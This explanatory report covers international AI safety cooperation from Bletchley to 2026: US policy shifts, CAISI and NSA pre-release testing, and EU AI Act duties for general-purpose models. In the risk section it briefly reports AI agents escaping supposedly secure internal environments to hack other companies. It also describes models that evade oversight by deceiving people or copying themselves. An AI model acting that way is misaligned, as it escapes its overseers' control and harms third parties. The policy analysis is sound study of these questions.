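# International cooperation on AI safety after the 2025 change in US policy

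## What does international cooperation on AI safety consist of?

International cooperation on AI safety is joint work by governments to understand and reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and the loss of human control over AI systems. It took shape in 2023, when the G7 group of rich democracies agreed a code of conduct for AI developers and the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. So far it has consisted mostly of meetings, scientific reports, testing plans and voluntary promises, and very little of it is legally binding. The United States helped build it but turned away from much of it from January 2025.

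### Frontier AI and the severe risks

The cooperation concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software or answering questions in biology, because its developers train it on very large amounts of data instead of programming each skill. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines the frontier by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, and also includes specialised systems that could do harm. Because the definition is relative and sets no fixed size or amount of computing power, it covers different models each year. This makes laws harder to draft but is probably unavoidable.

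Governments have also partly defined "severe risk". At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU singled out two dangers (Australian Government, *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, 2024). One is a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups make, obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that could evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, deceiving people, or copying and adapting itself without permission. The Bletchley governments had already named cybersecurity as a special concern.

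The evidence for these risks is uneven. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) recorded that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In one competition, an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. The report judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. That judgement needs to be reconsidered because in the summer of 2026 agents at OpenAI and Anthropic reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies, according to *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026).

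### Why one country's rules are not enough

A government can regulate the companies on its soil and the products on its market, but neither works well for frontier models. Companies sell access over the internet to customers almost anywhere, so most countries use models that they had no part in testing. In *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement published by the UK government, ten countries and the EU acknowledged this problem and said that each government would ensure outside testing of models developed in its country and share the results, where it safely could, with countries where people would use the models.

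Copying is harder to deal with. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whose developer has released its weights (the numbers that training produces). Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards and run it without monitoring. A later ban in the developer's home country does not disable copies abroad. Theft has much the same effect, since whoever steals an unreleased model's weights gets the model without paying to train it. When someone uses a model for a cyberattack, the attacker, the victim and the developer may be in three different countries.

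*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, concluded that no single country can easily handle every step from spotting a risk to responding to an incident. That seems right, but it does not mean every country must agree on everything. Only a few countries host frontier developers, and strict rules in those countries would cover most frontier models where they are developed. However, those countries include the United States and China, which compete with each other, and either government may fear that imposing costly tests alone would give its rival the lead.

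### Five functions of cooperation

International cooperation on AI safety can be divided into five functions: talking, shared science, shared testing, incident warning and common rules. Governments can cooperate well on one and hardly at all on another.

One form of cooperation is dialogue, in which officials from different governments meet regularly to discuss AI risk. In September 2026, for example, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), match closely, except that the Chinese one uses "AI" where the American one uses "SI". The purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits,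 and neither government promised to agree on anything.

Shared science gives governments with different interests a common body of evidence to argue from. The leading example is the *International AI Safety Report*, which the governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned. More than 100 experts advised on the 2026 edition, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the content and recommended no policies, which is probably why governments that disagree about policy can support the report. The published list of nominators includes China but not the United States.

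Shared testing means that governments examine models by common methods or share their results with each other. The group behind the Bletchley testing statement planned to do both with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The UK's contribution was to launch its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024), four developers had agreed at Bletchley to open their systems to tests before release, but Politico found the following April that three of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

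Incident warning is a faster and narrower form of cooperation, in which one government tells another that a serious AI accident or attack is under way, in time for the other to act. The United States and China agreed to set up a direct channel for such warnings alongside their dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about its own models. As of mid-November 2026, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

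Common rules put the same requirements on developers in several countries. An early example is the G7 code of conduct, which lists eleven actions for any organisation that develops advanced AI, wherever it is based.

For each function, survival, decay and ending look different:

| Function | Survives if | Decays if | Ends if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking | Officials with real authority keep meeting about AI risk | Meetings slip, lose key states or drift to other subjects | Governments cancel the talks or stop scheduling them |
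| Shared science | Experts from rival states keep producing a joint assessment that governments use | Major states withdraw experts or money, or ignore the findings | The joint assessments stop |
| Shared testing | Government testers reach the newest models and exchange results | They exchange only general methods, or test models already on sale | Governments stop working together on tests |
| Incident warning | Named officials staff the line, know what to report and practise using it | The line exists but nobody drills or uses it | A government closes the line or refuses to answer |
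| Common rules | Developers in several countries meet the same requirements and someone checks | Signatories miss deadlines or loosen their promises at no cost | Governments or companies disown the rules |

Decay is the hardest of these to spot from outside, because governments seldom announce that they have lost interest in a process. A summit can still open on schedule and produce a signed statement after the technical work behind it has stopped.

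### Kinds of commitment

A binding commitment creates an obligation under international law, usually through a treaty that states sign and ratify. A state that wants to leave must normally take a formal step. The Seoul ministers affirmed that states should act consistently with two such treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention.

A non-binding commitment is a political promise that a government can fail to keep without breaking the law. Its verbs usually show that it is non-binding. On AI itself, the same ministers said that they "plan to collaborate" on thresholds for severe risk, "with the ambition of developing proposals". Nearly all AI safety cooperation is non-binding. The main exception is a Council of Europe convention on AI from 2024.

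There is a decent case for non-binding promises in a field this young. Governments can agree on them in months, revise them as the technology changes, and make commitments that their parliaments would never ratify. The promises can also become law later. Bengio and colleagues report that while most risk management by AI companies remains voluntary, a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of the practices into law. The drawback is that a new government can abandon the promises without notice or penalty. A treaty makes that harder but does not guarantee compliance. For that, states need a way to verify that the others are keeping their word. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an inspectorate to do this, but the Biological Weapons Convention does not.

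Cooperation also varies by the number of parties. Multilateral cooperation involves many states, usually through an organisation or process open to all of them, such as the United Nations. Minilateral cooperation involves a small group chosen for shared interests or capabilities, such as the G7. Bilateral cooperation involves two states. A large group has more legitimacy but tends to settle for vaguer language, while a small one can handle sensitive material but leaves others out, sometimes including those whose models cause the concern. The Bletchley summit illustrates this trade-off. China signed the broad declaration on risks on 1 November 2023, and the next day a smaller group, without China, agreed the plan to test models for national security dangers.

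### From Hiroshima to Seoul

The G7 was the first to act, starting the Hiroshima AI Process at its leaders' summit in Japan in May 2023. On 30 October, the leaders agreed a set of principles and a voluntary code for developers (National Law Review, *G7 Leaders Agree on Guiding Principles and Code of Conduct*, 2023). In the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, the G7 asks companies to test models before and after release, publish what the models can and cannot do, share information about incidents and guard model weights against theft. The risks to test for include chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The list is sensible and surprisingly detailed for 2023, but the G7 promised only to develop proposals for monitoring, and China is not a G7 member.

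China was among the 28 countries that, along with the EU, agreed to the Bletchley declaration. The others included the United States, India, Brazil, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. They agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and that many of its risks are "inherently international in nature", which was an achievement for governments that disagree on most things. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, "collaborating as appropriate". They set no limit on what anyone could build, and no deadline except to meet again in 2024.

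The group had already begun to split at the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Ten countries and the EU signed a leaders' declaration and a statement on safety science, in which they supported national safety institutes and an international network to link them. A larger group of 27 countries and the EU signed a ministerial statement promising to work on thresholds for severe risk. The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign. Brazil, which had signed at Bletchley, is also missing from the list of signatories. The ministers hoped to have proposals for thresholds ready for consideration before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This was weaker than the UK government's description in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which said countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The countries had agreed no thresholds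 by the end of 2024.

On paper, companies went further than governments. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, setting out the point at which a model's risks become intolerable, how the company would check whether a model had reached that point, and what it would do then. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not bring its risk back below that point.

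This pledge is the strongest in any of the Seoul documents, but the companies control nearly all of its terms. Each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and judges whether its own model has crossed them. No outside body can impose a penalty. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the pledge but said that it would "obviously" need regulation alongside it. The UK government published his remarks in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*.

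The companies' record since then is mixed. Four more firms joined, and MLex (2025) reported a significant increase in Chinese signatories. But METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted only twelve published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, and none were from Chinese companies. An earlier METR list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI and the French company Mistral among the signatories that had published nothing. Twelve is still far more than existed before Seoul, and the voluntary pledge moved most of its signatories to act. It had the least effect on Chinese companies, with which cooperation was already weakest.

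In 2024, US and Chinese officials also held a first round of AI talks in Geneva, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe AI by consensus, and the safety institutes launched their network. None of these measures gave governments a dependable way to warn one another of an emergency. The leaders at Seoul had mentioned monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents", but only as a possible part of their cooperation.

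That gap persisted. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. They found that only about a quarter had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and near misses domestically, and fewer than 30% had them for notifying other countries and holding joint exercises. The study would miss confidential channels, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

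## How did United States policy change in 2025 and 2026?

United States policy changed in two steps. Between January and July 2025, President Trump cancelled the AI safety policy he had inherited and replaced it with a plan to win a global race for AI dominance, partly by resisting international rules. In the spring and summer of 2026, as worry grew about the use of frontier models in cyberattacks, his administration began seeking early access to those models and restricting their export. The second step strengthened domestic testing but did little to restore American support for common international rules.

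### Revoking the Biden order

Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies, so a successor can cancel it without Congress's approval. Among other things, Biden's October 2023 order had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. It was one of 78 actions that Trump cancelled in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The reasons he gave there concern diversity programmes, immigration, climate policy and inflation, not AI.

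Three days later, Trump signed *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order, and agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. He gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. The order does not mention the US AI Safety Institute or other countries' rules, so foreign governments could not yet tell how far the change would go.

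### Two refusals in Paris

France hosted the third AI summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, the French government had already shifted the series away from its original subject by replacing "safety" in the title with "action", meaning investment and adoption. It invited more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries. The final declaration covered access to AI, jobs, the environment and cooperation on governance. CSIS counted 61 signatories, including regional blocs. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not.

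The two governments seem to have refused to sign for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson said that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The spokesperson added that Britain agreed with much of the text, and Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit. Asked whether Britain was following the American lead, the prime minister's spokesperson said they did not know the US position, according to Silicon UK's *US, UK Refuse To Sign AI Declaration*. The British explanation is believable, since the UK had focused the first summit on severe risks and the Paris text contained little about them.

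The US government declined to give its reasons, the Law Gazette reported, but CSIS relayed reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The best public evidence of those reasons is the speech Vice President JD Vance gave at the summit. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, took that line as a fair summary of the speech. Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) quoted him asking for international rules that foster AI "rather than strangles it", and warning that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments' growing scrutiny of US technology companies. He also criticised two EU laws, one on online content and one on privacy. He told countries tempted by cheap technology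 from authoritarian states that such a partnership "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master", DW reported.

The US refusal to sign the declaration did little harm to cooperation on AI safety, because the declaration contained little about safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement that Adamson and Madhani reported for the Associated Press, and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had urged countries not to sign. Vance's speech did more damage, because he told other governments that the United States, home to the leading AI companies, would now treat foreign regulation of those companies as a hostile act.

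### From safety institute to CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

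The centre's duties were less dramatic than the announcement. CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It was also to study foreign models for hidden backdoors. The risks named are only examples, but they do not include loss of control, which ministers at Seoul had listed alongside chemical and biological weapons. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the change on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

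The testing work stayed largely the same, but the international role changed considerably. Lutnick told CAISI to represent American interests abroad by guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", and to help ensure US dominance of international AI standards. The old institute had helped found a network with its foreign counterparts, and CAISI now had to work with some of them while opposing laws that their governments were writing.

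### The AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which Trump had ordered in January. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in "international AI diplomacy and security". The third is mostly about exports and keeping technology from adversaries. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for the government to sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". It also recommends that Washington press allies to adopt US export controls, possibly by using tariffs.

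In a passage on international governance, the administration names the United Nations, the OECD (a club of mostly rich economies), the G7, the G20 and others as bodies that have proposed AI frameworks. It says the United States supports like-minded nations working together, but that too many of these efforts have promoted burdensome regulation or vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies seeking to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. The administration wants American diplomats to argue "vigorously" inside those bodies for a different approach, and the plan does not recommend leaving them.

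### The case against global rules

A strong version of the administration's case is that nobody knows yet which AI risks will prove serious, and international rules are especially hard to correct because many governments must agree to each change. If negotiators guess wrong, the world loses whatever AI would have produced in medicine, science and business until the rules are corrected. On this view, a government should wait for evidence of a particular danger and then address it.

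Rules also tend to favour companies that already dominate a market, because large developers can afford the lawyers and auditors that a reporting duty requires, while a start-up may not be able to. Vance told the Paris audience that restricting AI now would "unfairly benefit incumbents", and argued that the EU's privacy law had already hurt small firms by making it complicated to put a product on the market.

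Another argument for the policy is that if the United States slows its companies to honour an agreement that China signs and ignores, American companies will lose ground and nobody will be safer. The administration adds in the plan that countries unable to buy American AI will buy from America's rivals. *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the freedom to innovate and invest the key to winning. The administration also responds in the plan to the objection that somebody must look out for severe risks. It argues that American models are the most advanced, so the dangers in them will probably appear later in adversaries' models, and the United States can learn most of what it needs by testing its own.

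The argument about innovation is weakest when applied to the agreements that existed in 2025. The Paris declaration was a short political statement with few concrete actions, and nearly all earlier agreements were voluntary too, so it is hard to see what they slowed down. Voluntary promises can turn into laws, but critics worried about that should object to the laws. French President Emmanuel Macron told the Paris summit that he too wanted less red tape, but that AI needs some regulation if people are to trust it. Alexandra Reeve Givens, who heads the Center for Democracy and Technology, made a similar point to Nextgov about systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

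The point about incumbents is the best of the three, but it is an objection more to badly drafted rules than to rules in general, since a legislature can limit the heavy duties to the few companies that train frontier models. It also applies to informal arrangements, which may favor the companies with the best connections.

The critics of the American plan have the stronger case on China. Trisha Ray, in the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, argued that the White House undervalued its power to set the agenda in international bodies, including its power to keep proposals from being considered. China signed the statement in Paris, and three days after the American plan came out it published its own, which favoured multilateral cooperation. In the same collection, Kenton Thibaut welcomed the aim of countering China in these bodies but pointed out that the State Department faced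 deep cuts, including among staff who knew them well. The plan relies on vigorous diplomacy, which would be harder with fewer diplomats.

China might still sign an agreement and then break it. Verification is the usual way to address that risk, but the administration did not propose any in the plan.

### What stopped and what continued

By the end of 2025, the United States had ended the requirement under Biden's order that developers report their safety tests, and had stopped supporting broad summit declarations. It had also dropped most of the earlier policy's vocabulary. The American action plan never uses the phrase "AI safety", according to *The AI Action Plans*, Just Security's comparison of the American and Chinese plans. The administration also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risk.

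Much of the technical work continued under other names. The plan calls for research on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on how to keep AI systems under control. It gives CAISI the lead in testing whether frontier models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. It also includes a section on responding to AI incidents. Just Security judged the American plan more detailed on frontier risks than the Chinese one, but found that both governments ranked safety below growth.

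At a hearing in January 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI would benefit from more resources. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, said it probably needed close to $100 million a year. FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports both remarks. The Daily Signal reported that the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run the centre, then replaced him with Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, while Burns was still being onboarded.

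### Testing in 2026

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate some of their models before release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models the public had not seen. Fortune (2026) described the administration as embracing oversight policies it had once rejected.

A month later Trump added a second testing system, run by the security agencies. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Under section 3 of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, officials had 60 days to set up the process. It works in four steps:

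1. The agencies develop a classified set of tests for what a model can do in a cyberattack, and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, decides whether a particular model has reached that level.
3. A developer that has chosen to take part gives the government up to 30 days of access to a covered model.
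4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, so that they can strengthen their defences early.

The 30 days were a compromise. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a memo by the lobbying firm BGR, reports that a rejected draft from May allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14.

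The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). It did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The text was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

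Keeping some of this secret makes sense, since a public list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But outsiders cannot tell whether the process works. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who has met it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that no public criteria exist for becoming a trusted partner. The lack of criteria is awkward for an administration that worries about incumbents, because early access to the best models is valuable and nobody outside government can see why one company gets it and another does not. The process also covers only cyber capabilities, so tests for biological and chemical risks still depend on CAISI's voluntary agreements.

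The administration soon went beyond voluntary measures. Within two weeks of the order, Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic, and the confrontation led to the takedown of the company's Fable and Mythos models. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) called the result, in effect, a licensing regime that might eventually extend to other developers. Anthropic has since released newer versions of both models, but the episode showed that the US government can stop a frontier model without a new law or a published standard.

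CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the president's preferred term for AI. NIST still describes it as the industry's main point of contact for testing. In November 2026, an Associated Press story carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The version in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) added that the "tiny" body had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Foreign testers can still talk to CAISSI, but they can learn less from it and have less reason to assume that its findings are independent.

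### Pressure from companies, staff and Congress

Some of the strongest domestic pressure for a different policy came from inside the AI industry. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) treated the leaders' statements as new commitments.

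More detailed proposals followed in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed a law that would require frontier developers to carry out risk assessments and allow outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman proposed instead that the companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The companies would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate.

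David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that an industry has bent regulation to its own benefit, and the charge is a sharper version of Vance's point about incumbents. It has some force, because compulsory assessments and resident evaluators would burden a challenger more than Anthropic. But a compulsory wait would set back the leading company most, so it would be odd for a market leader to lobby for one only to protect its lead.

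Antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement among the companies themselves, because it forbids competitors to collude in restricting what they sell. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' support for a slowdown was an illegal agreement of this kind. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman thought that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Amodei's route, a legal requirement to slow down, largely avoids the antitrust problem because the companies would not need to agree with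 each other.

Such a requirement would have to come from Congress, where members had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), a comparison by the AI policy publication Transformer, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

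| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan), revised version | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions do to third parties, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow; most measures would take 18 months to start |

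The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. A federal law is therefore unlikely soon. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed early in 2027, most of it would not take effect before mid-2028.

### What reaches foreign policy

Most of this argument is about what American companies may do at home. The staff letter is the clearest exception, because the signatories asked Washington to support an international effort. It is unclear whether the letter influenced the September agreement with China. The bills could indirectly protect users abroad, because a regulator with legal powers might catch dangers in unreleased models that voluntary testing would miss. However, the US government would not have to share what it learned.

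Export controls have a more immediate effect on other countries. When the Commerce Department decides who may supply a frontier model to foreigners, it also decides which foreign companies, agencies and safety institutes can use or examine it. Axios reported that Lutnick discussed wider access with other governments on the sidelines of the June 2026 G7 summit, days after he imposed the controls. Washington could ask for common safety practices in return for access. The action plan suggests a different bargain, in which partners buy American technology and adopt American export controls.

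At Seoul in 2024, the United States and other governments set out to develop shared thresholds for severe risk. The US testing system now includes a process for setting such a threshold for cyberattacks, but the details are classified and other governments had no stated part in writing it. American officials could show the threshold privately to close allies, but rules that also covered China or India would need one that those governments could read.

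## Where do the United States and Europe still agree on AI rules?

American and European officials still broadly agree on which dangers frontier models pose and on what a careful developer should do about them. They disagree about whether governments should compel developers to do it, and the Trump administration objects most to compulsion by foreign governments. The EU's AI Act has imposed binding rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has also been able to fine companies that break them, and most of the leading companies subject to the rules are American.

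### General-purpose models under the AI Act

The Act sets two levels of duty for companies that make general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took at least 10^23 floating-point operations, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, so the total measures the computing used to train the model.

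The stricter level applies to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models, could seriously harm public health, security or fundamental rights in the EU, and could spread through the many products that use those models. Under *Article 51* in the European Commission's published text, the law presumes that a model belongs at this level if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the lower figure. The Commission can also add a model below this threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

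A computing threshold lets a company know before it starts training whether the stricter rules will apply. But the threshold is crude, because better training methods can produce a dangerous model with less computing. The Commission acknowledged in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that the set of systemic-risk models would change over time, and the Act requires the Commission to revise the threshold when necessary. The NSA's classified test for cyber risks instead assesses what a model can do, which is a better measure of danger.

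Every maker of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces these duties, along with an exception that frees makers of open-source models from the first two unless the model carries systemic risk. Makers of systemic-risk models have four more duties, which appear in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

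- evaluate the model by up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale or use
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

A developer that followed the G7's voluntary 2023 code of conduct would already be doing most of what European rules require. The United States agreed to that code, so its disagreement with Europe is mainly about whether such commitments should be legally binding.

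### The code of practice

The Act leaves many details unspecified, such as how thorough an evaluation must be. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice to fill them in, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to makers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting its duties.

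Under the safety chapter, signatories write a safety framework, decide in advance which levels of risk they will not accept, and send the AI Office a report on each model. They must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The code also sets deadlines for first reports of incidents, ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. Most of this would be familiar to the companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The code improves on those commitments because a regulator receives the documents and can ask questions about them.

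Most of the large Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. TechInformed reported that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the rest "overreach". No Chinese company was on the list. Meta refused to sign. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act, according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025).

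Meta's refusal does not exempt it from the law and could lead to a larger fine, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets one. Meta, like OpenAI and Anthropic, did join about 190 organisations in signing a separate European code on labelling AI-generated content, according to *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The Chinese model developers signed neither code. Agreement is therefore easier to find between Brussels and American companies than between Brussels and Chinese ones, whatever the White House thinks of the rules.

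### What the Commission can do since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can start by demanding documents and information. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second demand and then fine the company if it ignores that too, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains.

If the answers are not good enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model or have independent experts do so. Under Article 92, the Commission can ask for the model's source code and for access through an API, which lets outside software use the model. Under Article 93, the Commission can request safeguards if the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk. It can also ask the company to restrict sales of the model, or to withdraw or recall it.

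Article 101 of the EU AI Act caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €50 billion, the cap is €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings, hear its reply, and find that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

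These powers are stronger than those any American agency has under a published AI safety law, but the staff and equipment for using them are still modest. Before the powers took effect, about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, announced in July that the EU would expand its capacity to evaluate models, especially for cybersecurity, and aimed to have this running by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Until then, the Commission may not have enough skilled staff to use its right to inspect models.

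*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. The signatories complained that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and they want the EU to be able to check what companies report about their computing and test results. They are right about this weakness, and fines can't fix it, because a regulator has to detect a false statement before it can punish one.

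### American pressure and the Digital Omnibus

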